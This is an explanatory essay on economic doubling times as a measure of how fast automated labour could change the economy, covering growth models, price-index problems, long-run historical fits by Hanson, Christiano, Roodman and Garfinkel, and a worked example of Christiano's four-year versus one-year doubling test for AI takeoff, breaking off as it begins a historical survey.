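# Economic doubling times as a measure of how fast cheap automated labour would change the economy

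## What doubles, and how a doubling time is computed

An economic doubling time is the number of years an economy takes to double its output. Forecasters use it to describe how fast the economy would change if factories could manufacture labour. Factories already make machines that help build more factories, but the population that staffs them grows slowly. Robots and AI systems that did human work for much less than a wage would remove that limit. Under full automation, where production needs no human workers, an economy could reinvest its output in everything production requires, including labour. Damon Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates that physical output would then double roughly every year, compared with every few decades now. The meaning of such an estimate depends partly on the economics of growth and partly, more than one might expect, on what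 the forecaster counts.

### Growth rates and doubling times

The usual measure is world output, also called gross world product, which is the inflation-adjusted value of all the final goods and services the world produces in a year. Final goods exclude what one firm buys from another and uses up in making something else, so the steel in a car counts only as part of the car. But a machine tool that a factory buys and keeps does count, as investment. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the same total for a single country.

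If output grows by a fraction r each year, its doubling time in years is ln 2 / ln(1 + r). Growth of 3% a year gives about 23 years, 30% gives about 2.6 years, and 100% gives exactly one year. Economic models mostly use a continuous rate g, under which growth compounds at every instant and the doubling time is ln 2 / g, or about 0.69 / g. The two kinds of rate are nearly the same at 3%, but not at the faster rates in this literature. A continuous rate of 0.59 a year raises output by 80% over twelve months and doubles it in 1.2 years. Mistaking 0.59 for an ordinary annual increase of 59% would give a doubling time of 1.5 years.

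The number of doublings in any increase is the base-2 logarithm of the growth factor. A tenfold rise is 3.3 doublings, and a thousandfold rise is almost exactly ten.

World output currently takes between 20 and 28 years to double, depending partly on how national outputs are added together. The World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects* (2026) gives growth of 2.9% for 2025 and a June forecast of 2.5% for 2026 when it converts those outputs at market exchange rates. The same table gives 3.5% and 2.9% with purchasing-power weights, which account for local prices and so give poorer, faster-growing countries a bigger share of the total. Later forecasts for 2026 are a little higher. The International Monetary Fund forecast 3.1% in October, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026), and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and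 Development projected 3.2% in December, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026). At a steady 3.2%, output doubles every 22 years.

In most of this literature, "explosive growth" means world output growing by more than 30% a year, about ten times the present pace. Tom Davidson used that threshold in 2021. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, exclude rebounds by requiring a year's output to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. If world output fell by 40% in a disaster and then grew by 50% in a year, it would still be 10% below its old peak, so that growth would not qualify.

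### Why a fixed workforce limits growth

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews the theory. Output depends on capital (machines and buildings) and on labour. At present the two are complements, so more of one is of limited use without more of the other. Capital accumulates as output grows but labour does not, so labour becomes the scarce input. Sustained growth has therefore needed technology that makes each worker more productive. In the developed world, such technology has raised productivity per worker by about 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution.

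In a common textbook production function, each extra machine adds less output than the last if the workforce stays the same. When capital earns about a third of all income, as it does now, output is proportional to the cube root of capital. Doubling the machines then raises output by 26%, and having ten times as many machines little more than doubles it.

Wear slows growth further, because it rises in proportion to the number of machines. An economy whose capital is worth three years of output might invest 24% of its output and lose 5% of its capital to wear each year. Investment initially adds 8% a year to the capital stock and wear removes 5%, so capital grows by 3%. By the time capital has doubled, output is only 26% higher and capital is worth 4.8 years of output. Investing 24% of output now adds only 5% to capital, which just replaces what wears out, so growth stops until technology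 improves.

Binder describes the same problem from the investor's side. Investors don't build a second factory without workers to staff it, so Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

### Growth when machines supply the labour

In Trammell and Korinek's simplest model of automation a machine is a perfect substitute for a worker, and output is

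Y = AK + BL

where K is capital, L is the human workforce, B is what a worker produces in a year and A is what a unit of capital produces in a year. Since capital and output are here the same stuff, A is also the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. The human term BL stays put while AK grows, so before long output is nearly proportional to capital. Capital itself changes by what the economy saves minus what wears out: sAK − dK, with s the savings rate (the share of output that goes into investment) and d the share of capital that wears out each year. Dividing by K gives the growth rate:

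g = sA − d

One over A is the capital-output ratio, the value of equipment and buildings divided by the output they produce in a year. So growth equals the savings rate divided by the capital-output ratio, minus depreciation. Here are three illustrative cases, all with depreciation of 5% a year:

| Savings rate | Capital-output ratio | Continuous growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 3 | 3% | 23 years |
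| 60% | 3 | 15% | 4.6 years |
| 60% | 1 | 55% | 1.3 years |

This economy, with savings of 24% and a capital-output ratio of 3, is the one that stalled in the earlier example. Automation removes the ceiling, so its 3% growth now continues indefinitely but does not speed up. Faster growth requires more saving or capital that reproduces itself quickly. To grow by 30% a year, the economy would have to invest 94% of its output with a capital-output ratio of 3, or 31% with a ratio of 1.

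Both numbers would probably change in ways that shorten the doubling time. Investment is low today partly because labour is scarce, and Binder expects countries and companies that control the machines to reinvest most of their output to keep up with one another. He estimates that an economy that reinvests only half its output would double every 20 months. Trammell and Korinek are less definite about saving. A higher return on capital can make people save more or less, though automation would also shift income from wage earners to owners of capital, who currently save a larger share of it. The capital-output ratio could fall because today's capital stock includes many houses and shops that an economy focused on expansion would not need to copy. Binder uses an input-output calculation to estimate the ratio without them.

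Erdil and Besiroglu analyse a related model in which investment buys either ordinary capital or AI workers, and technology does not improve. They find that growth exceeds 30% a year if an AI system able to replace one worker costs no more than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the savings rate. They estimate that such a system would cost about $15,000, based on a best guess that the human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and on the price of machine-learning hardware at the time. At that cost, a savings rate of 20% is enough to reach the 30% growth threshold, and Western countries have saved at that rate in the past.

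The result depends heavily on the brain estimate. If matching a worker took ten times as much computing, the cost would reach $150,000 and the economy would have to save everything it produced. The calculation also assumes that software will use its hardware as efficiently as a brain does. But it holds hardware prices constant, and they have been falling for decades.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

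As long as s, A and d stay fixed, growth in this model is exponential, so a single doubling time describes the whole path. Robin Hanson uses doubling times this way when he describes history as a series of growth modes, each with its own roughly steady doubling time.

If technology keeps raising A, each doubling takes less time than the one before. In Trammell and Korinek's illustration, the number of robots doubles in year one and triples in year two. The standard mathematical form is hyperbolic growth, in which the yearly addition to output is proportional to output raised to some power c greater than 1. (With c equal to 1, growth is exponential.) Each doubling then takes 2^(1−c) times as long as the one before. With c equal to 2 the factor is one half, so a doubling that takes 20 years is followed by one of 10 years, then 5, then 2.5, and the infinite series adds up to 40 years. Output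 cannot become infinite, so any such equation must stop describing the economy before that point, though it can describe many doublings first. A doubling time for a hyperbolic path needs a date, because the next doubling will be shorter.

Acceleration alone does not prove that growth is hyperbolic. Suppose automated production makes up a tenth of output and doubles every year, while the rest of the economy stands still. Total output grows by 10% in the first year, 18% in the second, 31% in the third and 47% in the fourth. The automated part grows at the same rate throughout, but its share of output rises, so the overall growth rate climbs towards a plateau of 100% a year. An observer with only four years of data could easily mistake this for the start of hyperbolic growth.

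### The same change, measured at different prices

The discussion so far treats output as a single good. Actual output includes chairs, haircuts and electricity, which have to be added up using prices. If every quantity grows in the same proportion, the choice of prices doesn't affect measured growth. But cheap automated labour would probably make some goods far more abundant than others, and the doubling time would then depend heavily on which prices are used.

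A hypothetical economy produces 50 chairs and 50 haircuts, each selling for $1. Automation raises the number of chairs to 5,000 and leaves haircuts at 50. The price of a chair falls to one cent, a haircut still costs $1, and people still spend half their money on each. Measured at the starting prices, output rises 50.5-fold, from $100 to $5,050. Measured at the final prices, it rises about twofold, from $50.50 to $100. A geometric average, the square root of the growth factor for chairs (100) times the one for haircuts (1), gives tenfold. The table also shows the doubling time each answer implies if the change took ten years.

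| Method | Increase in output | Doublings | Average yearly growth | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prices | 50.5-fold | 5.7 | 48% | 1.8 years |
| Geometric average | 10-fold | 3.3 | 26% | 3.0 years |
| Final prices | about 2-fold | 1.0 | 7% | 10 years |

This economy's growth is explosive by the 30% standard when measured at starting prices but not by the other two methods, though the facts are the same in all three. At final prices, the number of chairs hardly affects measured growth. A million times as many chairs, with half of spending still on haircuts, would also count as a twofold increase in output.

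Starting prices have the opposite fault. Jess Riedel, commenting on Trammell's *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (2025), points out that a transistor cost about $1,000 in 1949 and that the world now makes almost a sextillion (10²¹) of them a year. At 1949 prices, those transistors alone would be worth about 10²⁴ dollars, an absurd measure of how much richer the world has become. The essayist John Wentworth has nevertheless defended old prices as the best guide to how strange the present would look to someone from the past. Trammell answers that if someone found a way to make caviar cheaply, and cars that run on caviar took over, output at this year's prices could grow enormously while life went on much as before.

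### How official statistics handle prices

Statistical agencies avoid both extremes by chaining. They compare each year only with the year before, using prices from one or both of those years, and then multiply the yearly growth factors together. The growth rate of output is in effect an average of the growth rates of all goods, weighted by each good's share of spending. *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a good that accounts for 20% of spending and grows by 1%, which adds 0.2% to the total.

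If the changes in the chair economy are spread evenly over ten years, chaining considerably narrows the gap between the extremes. The ten-year increase is 13-fold using each year's opening prices and 7.7-fold using each year's closing prices. Using steps shorter than a year brings both figures closer to 10-fold.

Chaining keeps the weights up to date, but it also reduces a good's influence on the index if the good becomes cheap and spending moves elsewhere. In an example from Trammell, an economy produces a single good, and output grows by 2% a year. Automation then raises productivity by 30% a year and makes a new good possible. People already have about as much of the old good as they want at its current price, so all the extra capacity goes into the new one. After 14 years, the old good accounts for 1/67 of spending. Productivity in the old good then starts to double every year, while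 productivity in the new one stops rising. Measured growth is 100% divided by 67, or 1.5% a year, which is slower than before automation. Without the new good, measured growth would have been 100%, but everyone would have been worse off.

Riedel objects that this problem is old, since slow-growing goods have always held down the average, and that the result in the example comes from people's tastes, with or without automation. Riedel seems right about the mechanism, but the practical point still holds, because forecasting measured output then requires forecasting what people will want once present goods are cheap.

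A chained index tracks well-being properly only if everyone has the same tastes and the rich divide their budgets in the same proportions as the poor. Because neither is true, measured output can depend on the order of events. In Trammell's example, people who consume only food invent string quartets, enjoy them for some years and then give them up. They end up with as much food as if the quartets had never existed, but measured output is lower because quartet output grew more slowly than food output and pulled down the average growth rate while the quartets lasted.

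Import AI's *AI oversight is difficult* quotes an estimate that the AI sector produced about $250 billion of output in 2025 and that this output, adjusted for quality, was growing by some 2,600% a year, or doubling roughly every two and a half months. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP failing to capture AI* (2026) explains that revenues grow far more slowly because the price of any given level of AI capability falls almost as fast as the quantity rises. Statistical agencies have long made a similar adjustment for computers. A machine with the features of a standard 2005 model cost three-quarters less by 2018, so each dollar of spending counted as four times as much computer, even though few buyers in 2018 wanted the 2005 model.

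### Counting physical things instead

Some authors therefore leave prices out of their estimates. Binder does not convert his estimate into GDP because, he argues, an industrial explosion would upend the prices the conversion needs. He adds that military power and material abundance depend on how much gets built, whatever it sells for. At the maximum growth rate he computes, every industry expands in the same proportion, so the doubling time is the same whatever prices are used. But his fastest-growing economy produces machinery, materials, energy and factories. Its output could double every year without any increase in the supply of doctors or babysitters, so its doubling time measures industrial capacity and is a poor guide to how well people live.

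Energy use is the simplest physical measure, since kilowatt-hours can be added up without using prices. It suits questions about physical limits. Trammell and Korinek note that humanity consumes energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface, which leaves room for about twelve doublings. But energy use misses gains in efficiency. Replacing a chip with one that does ten times the work on the same electricity leaves energy use unchanged.

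A count of robots measures the growth of the artificial workforce directly, but early on it overstates the effect on the economy. Going from a thousand robots to a million takes about ten doublings, but would add little to a world workforce of billions. A count also gives a clumsy robot the same weight as a skilled one.

Capital is the quantity that compounds in the growth formula, but statisticians measure it in money, which raises the same problem with prices. Capital can also grow faster than consumption. Trammell and Korinek show that if machines can make machines without human labour but consumer goods still require it, consumption may grow at only a fraction of the rate of capital. If that fraction is one third and capital doubles every year, consumption doubles every three years.

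World output is the broadest measure, and the only one that includes services and new products. Erdil and Besiroglu deliberately use it, defining explosive growth by the figures that good statistical agencies would publish. Their 30% figure and Binder's yearly doubling therefore refer to different quantities, and converting one to the other depends on how spending is divided. If output of manufactured goods doubles every year and everything else stays constant, chained output grows by 41% a year when manufactured goods make up half of spending and by 7% when they make up a tenth. Trammell's example of slow measured growth assumes that people immediately consume everything they produce. But during an industrial explosion, an economy would spend much of its income on new machines. This investment counts in GDP, so the official growth rate would stay much closer to the physical one while the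 building lasted.

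## Measuring a transition against past changes in growth

Growth in world output has sped up at least twice before. Farming took a few thousand years to replace hunting and gathering, and the Industrial Revolution took only a few centuries, but it began in an economy that was already growing much faster. Output took about 900 years to double among farmers, compared with more than 200,000 years among hunter-gatherers. Both changes can be measured on one scale by how many times faster output doubled afterwards and what fraction of an old doubling time the change took. These ratios can then be applied to today's economy, which doubles every 20 to 28 years.

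### Where the long-run figures come from

Nobody measured world output before modern times, so economists reconstruct it, mostly from estimates of population. Much of this literature uses a series by the economic historian Brad De Long, whose *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C. – Present* (1998) multiplies population by income per person. He takes his population figures from earlier work, which puts the world's population at 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500. He observes that between 1820 and the Second World War the world's population grew faster as people became richer. Each extra percentage point of yearly population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person, in 1990 dollars. He assumes the same relation held earlier and works out each period's income from its population growth, so his preferred output figures before 1820 rest entirely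 on population estimates.

De Long also adjusts for new kinds of goods. About three-quarters of spending today goes on things that did not exist in 1800, so he multiplies growth since then by four, which adds two doublings. He calls this step somewhat arbitrary and also publishes a series without it, labelled "ex-Nordhaus" after the economist William Nordhaus, who had argued that standard measures understate growth by ignoring new goods. Between 1950 and 2000, output doubled about every 15 years in the adjusted series and about every 18 years in the unadjusted one.

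### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson derives his growth modes from this long-run record. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) uses De Long's adjusted series but replaces the figures before 10,000 BC with newer estimates, which begin with about ten thousand people two million years ago. The May 2000 revision fits two equations to the resulting 54 data points.

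One equation adds up exponentials:

Y = c₁ · 2^(t/T₁) + c₂ · 2^(t/T₂) + …

Each term has its own doubling time T. A fast-growing term can start out too small to notice and later dominate the total, just as a small automated sector would in a stagnant economy. The best fit has four terms. Three correspond to hunting, farming and industry, with doubling times of 230,000, 860 and 15 years. The other term doubles every 58 years and dominates from 1730 to 1903. Hanson finds this term hard to interpret and thinks it appears only because a plain sum makes transitions too abrupt.

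He prefers an equation that lets the abruptness vary, known as a constant-elasticity combination:

Y = (X^a + Z^a)^(1/a)

Here X is what the old mode would produce by itself, Z is what the new mode would produce, and a is a constant. If a equals 1, this is the plain sum. A larger a makes growth switch more sharply to the faster mode, and an a close to zero makes the change slow. At any moment, the growth rate of Y is an average of the two modes' growth rates, with a weight of Z^a / (X^a + Z^a) on the new one. The fit gives these modes:

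| Mode | Doubling time | Dominant from | Doublings of output | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 8.9 | about 155-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 | 246-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | more than 9.2 so far | 144-fold |

The speed-up for hunting is relative to the growth of animal brains. The largest brains doubled in size about 16 times, once every 34 million years. Hanson includes them as an earlier growth mode but concedes that brain size is not obviously comparable with output. He is interested in the roughly similar factors by which the other modes multiplied output. Hunting multiplied it by about 480 and farming by about 190, and industry had already multiplied it by almost 600.

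The constant a is 2.4 for the change to farming, which makes that change sharp. Hanson attributes this to farming competing with hunting for land and labour. For industry, a is only 0.094, perhaps because better farming freed workers for factories, which in turn improved farming. Because a is so small, the weight on industry takes about 210 years to rise from a quarter to three-quarters, and it reaches a half only in 2020. This slow transition explains how an economy that doubled about every 15 years in 2000 could belong to a mode with a doubling time of 6.3 years.

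That part of the fit has not matched later growth. Equal weights in 2020 imply growth of 5.7% a year and rising. Officially measured growth is about 3%, and De Long's allowance for new goods would add only about 0.7 percentage points.

The transitions to farming and industry were both short compared with the doubling times they replaced. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson says the change to farming took a few millennia, or one or two per cent of a hunting-era doubling time. In *Flexible Law Wins*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he says each transition took less than a quarter of an old doubling time, which for industry means less than about 225 years. The four-term fit is consistent with this, since its unexplained mode lasted 173 years, a fifth of farming's 860-year doubling time.

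### Extrapolating to a doubling time of weeks

Hanson's forecast assumes that the next transition will resemble the earlier ones. It has three parts.

1. **The new doubling time.** The industrial mode doubles every 6.3 years, or 329 weeks. Dividing by the past speed-ups of 144, about 155 and 246 gives 2.3, 2.1 and 1.3 weeks.
2. **The date.** If industry lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. If it lasts for 16 doublings, like brain growth, the date is 2072. Counting only the doublings of the industrial term itself, after it becomes dominant, gives 2067, 2075 or 2120.
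3. **The length of the transition.** A quarter of a 15-year doubling time is just under four years, which Hanson rounds to about five.

The preferred equation also makes the transition short. If a stays the same, a transition's length is proportional to the doubling time of the new mode. The middle of the industrial transition took 210 years, so the same stage would take about 18 months for a mode 144 times faster than industry. A lead-in of a few years comes first, when the new mode has little weight but grows so fast that it already affects the total. In Hanson's illustration, the new mode first shows up in 2041, when it raises the growth rate by 6% of its previous value. By 2047, output has grown by a larger factor than it did between two million BC and 2040.

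Hanson suggests that a new growth mode may need an economy of some minimum size, which would explain why it did not begin earlier. He expects the next mode to come from machine intelligence, and has separately modelled an economy with machine labour. No single sector is large enough to produce such a change in growth, but wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries.

Hanson's other texts give different figures for the next doubling time. In June 1998, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998) put it at between one month and four years. The four-term fit in the later paper gives 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. Its extra mode splits the industrial speed-up into two smaller ones, of about 15-fold and 4-fold, and the four-year figure comes from applying the 4-fold speed-up to a 15-year doubling time. The abstract of a still later version gives a doubling time "measured in days, not years".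 Another post on Overcoming Bias gives about a month, after a transition of ten years or less.

Hanson's article in IEEE Spectrum contains an arithmetic slip. He says that an economy doubling every 15 years would speed up between 60-fold and 250-fold, and so double every week to a month. Those speed-ups would give doubling times of three weeks to three months. A week to a month fits the 6.3-year doubling time, which the article does not mention. With the 22-year doubling time that recent official growth implies, the same speed-ups give about five weeks to four months.

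### The same history as continuous acceleration

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, interprets the history of economic growth as one long acceleration. In *Hyperbolic growth*, he uses De Long's ex-Nordhaus series to list how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0.

| Doubling ended in | Length in years |
|---|---|
| 1000 | 1,000 |
| 1570 | 600 |
| 1765 | 200 |
| 1860 | 100 |
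| 1900 | 40 |
| 1940 | 40 |
| 1960 | 20 |
| 1975 | 15 |
| 1995 | 20 |

The doubling time fell 40-fold, from 600 years to 15, over six doublings, with no step larger than threefold. This is compatible with Hanson's claim that the transition took less than a quarter of an old doubling time. The 210 years from 1765 to 1975 are less than a quarter of a 900-year doubling time, and output doubled five times during them. The transition looks sudden when measured against the old economy's doubling time, as Hanson does, but gradual when measured by the number of doublings that actually happened, as Christiano does. By Christiano's count, about half of history belongs to the periods of rapid acceleration around the farming and industrial revolutions, so acceleration is fairly common.

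Other analyses have found a similar pattern in the long-run data. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, also using the ex-Nordhaus series, reports that growth rates rose roughly in proportion to the size of the world economy. Slate Star Codex's *1960* (2019) plots doubling times on a logarithmic scale and finds a nearly straight line pointing to infinite growth in the early 21st century.

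The acceleration then stopped. In Christiano's list, the shortest doubling ended in 1975, and the one after 1995 took more than 20 years. De Long's adjusted series shows a milder slowdown, with the last three doublings before 2000 taking about 13, 15 and 18 years. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, published an explanation based on population. For most of history, more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. From about 1880, richer people had fewer children and this loop broke. AI systems that could do research and other work would restore it, because an economy can build more of them as it gets richer.

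Christiano expects acceleration to resume, though he has little idea whether it will start in 2025, 2045 or 2075. In his example, a 20-year doubling ends in 2025 and the next ones take 10, 5, 2, 1 and 0.5 years, with output doubling twice a year by mid-2043. His four-year/one-year test also assumes that doubling times will shrink in visible steps. A reader of the post objected that output had doubled three times since 1965 while its growth rate fell by almost half. This had apparently never happened before, and the reader argued that growth may therefore have peaked. Christiano grants that four decades is a long time, but he considers it more speculative to project those decades forward indefinitely than to project the longer trend.

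### Roodman's model of random growth

David Roodman tried to settle how well continuous acceleration fits. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, starts with the equation for hyperbolic growth:

dy/dt = s · y^(1+B)

Here y is world output and 1 + B is the power called c earlier. B is zero for exponential growth and positive for hyperbolic growth. Roodman adds a random shock at every instant, and each shock affects later growth because it changes the size of the economy. A plague, for example, can delay every later invention. Using data from 10,000 BC to 2019, he estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before.

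The economic argument for a positive B is that one person's use of an idea doesn't stop others from using it. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) gives an example in which labour, capital, skills and technology each begin at one unit and together produce one unit of output. In one generation, investment doubles all four. Doubling the labour, capital and skills doubles output, and better technology doubles it again, to four units. With four times as much to invest, the next generation adds four units to each input, tripling them all, and output rises ninefold, to 36. Growth stays constant in such models only if the economist assumes that technology or population grows at a fixed rate.

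Roodman simulated 10,000 histories with his model of economic growth, and actual output mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. Starting from output in 2019, the model gives a probability of about 1 in 10⁶⁹ that output never becomes infinite. The median date for output becoming infinite is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. Davidson reports in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that the same model gives an even chance that yearly growth reaches 30% by 2043.

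Roodman does not believe the prediction of infinite output, and takes it as a sign that the long-run economy is unstable and that the equation omits things that matter at high growth rates, such as the time people need to adopt an innovation. When he adds natural resources that production uses up, the simulated economy grows explosively and then collapses.

The model also fails a test that he ran himself. When he fitted it to the data before 1820, the actual output of 1820 came out at the 95th percentile of the simulated paths. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though each new fit included the growth up to the previous date. The four observations since 1990 were all low. In a correct model, such misses would not cluster, so the industrial acceleration looks more abrupt than the equation allows and recent growth looks too slow. Recent growth also doesn't fit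 the forecast date. A smooth curve with B equal to 0.55 that reached infinity in 2047 would have been growing by almost 7% a year in 2019, nearly twice the average since 2000.

Hanson's preferred equation fits the data with an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for a simple hyperbola that reached infinity in 2004. We should expect a closer fit, because his equations have eight adjustable constants and the hyperbola has three. Hanson also tested his equations by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The four-term sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the next century, and in De Long's adjusted series it grew 37-fold. The preferred equation predicted 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the midpoint of the industrial transition in 2060. Its estimate of the industrial doubling time barely changed, so Hanson concludes that these methods forecast growth rates better than they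 forecast dates.

### How reliable the old figures are

All of these fits depend on figures for periods with almost no records. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, found most of the premodern data extremely unreliable. In an influential 1993 paper, the economist Michael Kremer used population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC that, as far as Garfinkel could tell, come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. De Long takes his population figures from Kremer, and Hanson takes his output series from De Long.

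Agreement between datasets is little evidence that they are accurate, because they share sources. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) identifies only two serious attempts to estimate long-run world output, De Long's and the one begun by the economic historian Angus Maddison. Maddison relied heavily on a 1978 population atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones for everything before 1500. De Long's series uses the same atlas through Kremer. De Long warns that published population estimates are not correct just because they are similar.

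Small errors in these figures can change the conclusion. In De Long's data, population doubled about every 1,850 years between 10,000 BC and the year 1, and about every 1,130 years from then to 1500, which suggests that growth accelerated long before industry. If 230 million people were alive in the year 1, instead of 170 million, the doubling time was about 1,700 years in both periods and growth did not accelerate. In an exchange below Garfinkel's post, Christiano accepted that the figure for the year 1 could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

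Garfinkel concludes that growth clearly accelerated in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but finds almost no evidence that this continued an older trend. A one-off change fits the evidence at least as well. When he estimated B from population data up to 1700, the plausible range was −0.2 to 0.5, which includes the value for exponential growth. He also argues that foraging and farming economies may each have had their own limit on growth, because mobile foragers could not accumulate much capital and farming societies depended on plants and animals for nearly all their energy.

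Christiano replied that losing the data before 1500 mostly leaves us with our starting assumptions, and that before seeing the data, two unexplained jumps are no more likely than a noisy acceleration. The better data after 1500 show growth speeding up over several centuries, which fits his view. Garfinkel answered that a single transition lasting a few centuries would look the same. Roodman also objected that Garfinkel's post mostly tests whether B equals 1, as Kremer had found, though any positive B makes growth accelerate without limit. But he thought it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, and that all the episodes are in the past.

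Garfinkel seems right about the premodern evidence. The industrial acceleration is well established, and it shows that the doubling time of the whole world economy can fall by a factor in the tens within a few centuries. The slower growth of early societies is also well established in broad outline, since at anything like modern rates, 4 million people would have become far more than several hundred million in ten thousand years. How growth changed between early societies and the industrial acceleration is largely guesswork.

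A doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks is much more precise than this evidence allows. The range reflects only the differences between three past speed-ups, one of which concerns brains. It doesn't account for errors in the data or the choice of equation, and Hanson's other equation extends the range to four years. Holden Karnofsky also acknowledges in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* that there is no strong reason to expect growth modes to follow a regular pattern, though he considers Hanson's extrapolation a reasonable best guess if they do.

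### What each interpretation predicts

| Interpretation | Before the change | During the change | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth modes (Hanson) | Roughly steady growth, with little warning | About five years | A new steady doubling time, perhaps of weeks |
| Hyperbolic growth (Christiano, Roodman) | Growth that speeds up as output rises | A series of shorter and shorter doublings over two to four decades | Further acceleration until something limits it |
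| One-off industrial transition (Garfinkel) | Growth near today's rate, or lower | No prediction | No prediction |

After a 20-year doubling ends, hyperbolic growth takes two to four decades to reach the point where output doubles within a year, depending on how quickly the doublings shorten. In Christiano's example, this takes 18 years. With Roodman's estimate of B, it takes 40 years, during which output doubles seven times, each time taking longer than a year. Both schedules include several years in which growth is far above anything in the modern record but output still takes more than a year to double. On Hanson's path, that stage lasts about three years.

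Automation could raise growth even if Garfinkel is right, but the case would have to rest on the economics of machines that build machines. An economy that doubled every year would double 20 to 28 times as fast as today's. That is a smaller speed-up than either of Hanson's transitions in world output or the 40-fold fall in doubling times between 1570 and 1975.

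## The test of a four-year doubling before a one-year doubling

An economy could reach yearly doublings gradually or almost at once, and people would get far more warning if it happened gradually. Paul Christiano's February 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* proposed a test to tell the two apart. "Takeoff" here means the period in which AI goes from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" comes before the first one-year interval in which output doubles, and fast otherwise. He also predicts that an eight-year doubling will come before a two-year doubling, and implies that the pattern holds for other lengths.

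An economy that doubles in four years grows by an average of 19% a year, about six times the present rate, so even a slow takeoff would be very fast by ordinary standards. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "slow" for takeoffs lasting decades or centuries.

Christiano wanted to settle a disagreement about what the world will look like just before the most powerful AI systems arrive. He expects that before any system can make output grow by 100% a year, weaker systems will make it grow by perhaps 50%, probably years earlier. The most powerful systems would then arrive in a world already in upheaval, where governments and researchers had some experience of AI that transforms economies. On the opposing view, as he describes it, growth jumps from 3% a year to 3,000% without a period of growth at 30%. Just before the jump, the world would look much as it did in 2018,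 except that one group would be about to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.

### How to apply the test

Under this test, a takeoff is slow if output doubles over some four-year interval that ends by the time the first one-year doubling begins. If growth only speeds up, the four years just before the one-year doubling are the fastest, so only those years need checking.

Christiano's wording does not specify whether the four-year interval must end before the one-year interval begins. If the two can overlap, nearly every growth path passes the test, because output at least doubles over any four-year interval that contains a one-year doubling, unless it falls during the other three years. The test is informative only if the four-year interval must end first, and the calculations below assume this.

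It makes sense for the test to exclude rebounds from disasters, as Erdil and Besiroglu do for explosive growth. The test gives no useful answer if output never doubles within a year, because there is no one-year doubling for a four-year doubling to precede.

### A worked example

Suppose that human workers produce a constant output of 1 and that machine output is a perfect substitute for it, so total output is the sum of the two. Machine output, A, multiplies by m every year. Over one year the total goes from 1 + A to 1 + mA. It exactly doubles when

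1 + mA = 2(1 + A), or A = 1/(m − 2)

The first one-year doubling therefore starts when machine output reaches 1/(m − 2). If m is 2 or less, this never happens, because the total always grows more slowly than its fastest-growing part. For larger values of m, total output grows over the preceding four years by a factor of

(m − 1)m⁴ / ((m − 2)m⁴ + 1)

| Yearly multiple of machine output (m) | Machine output when the one-year doubling starts | Growth of total output in each of the four years before | Growth over the four years | Result |
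|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2 | 7%, 17%, 36%, 67% | 2.9-fold | Slow |
| 3 | 1 | 2%, 7%, 20%, 50% | 1.98-fold | Borderline |
| 10 | 0.125 | 0.01%, 0.1%, 1.1%, 11% | 1.12-fold | Fast |

The boundary is at m = 2.97. If human output grows by 3% a year instead of staying constant, the boundary rises to about 3.2.

In the bottom row, machine output rises tenfold every year. Total output barely changes until the year before the doubling, when it grows by 11%. It doubles the next year and grows sixfold the year after. Someone who followed only total output would see a sudden break, even though technical progress, measured by machine output, had been steady throughout.

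This path also shows why the test must use rolling twelve-month periods. Suppose machine output is 1.1 on 1 January. Total output has then more than doubled over the previous four calendar years, but grown by only 89% in the last of them. Calendar-year figures would therefore classify the takeoff as slow, even though output grows almost sixfold in the next twelve months. When m is 10, about one in ten starting points gives this result.

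The companion prediction, that an eight-year doubling comes before the first two-year doubling, is harder to satisfy. In this example, it holds only if m is below about 1.7. With m at 2.5, the path is slow by the main test but fast by this one. Output grows by just 24% in the eight years before the first two-year doubling begins, because that doubling starts while machine output is still less than a quarter of human output.

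Hyperbolic growth passes this test more easily. *Hyperbolic growth* gives an example in which a two-year doubling comes just before the one-year doubling. A hyperbolic path fails only if each doubling takes less than a quarter as long as the one before.

### Has world output ever failed the test?

AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applied a general version of the test to history. It looked for cases in which world output doubled in n years and no doubling in 4n years or less had finished before that one started. The output estimates came from Wikipedia, which took most of them from De Long.

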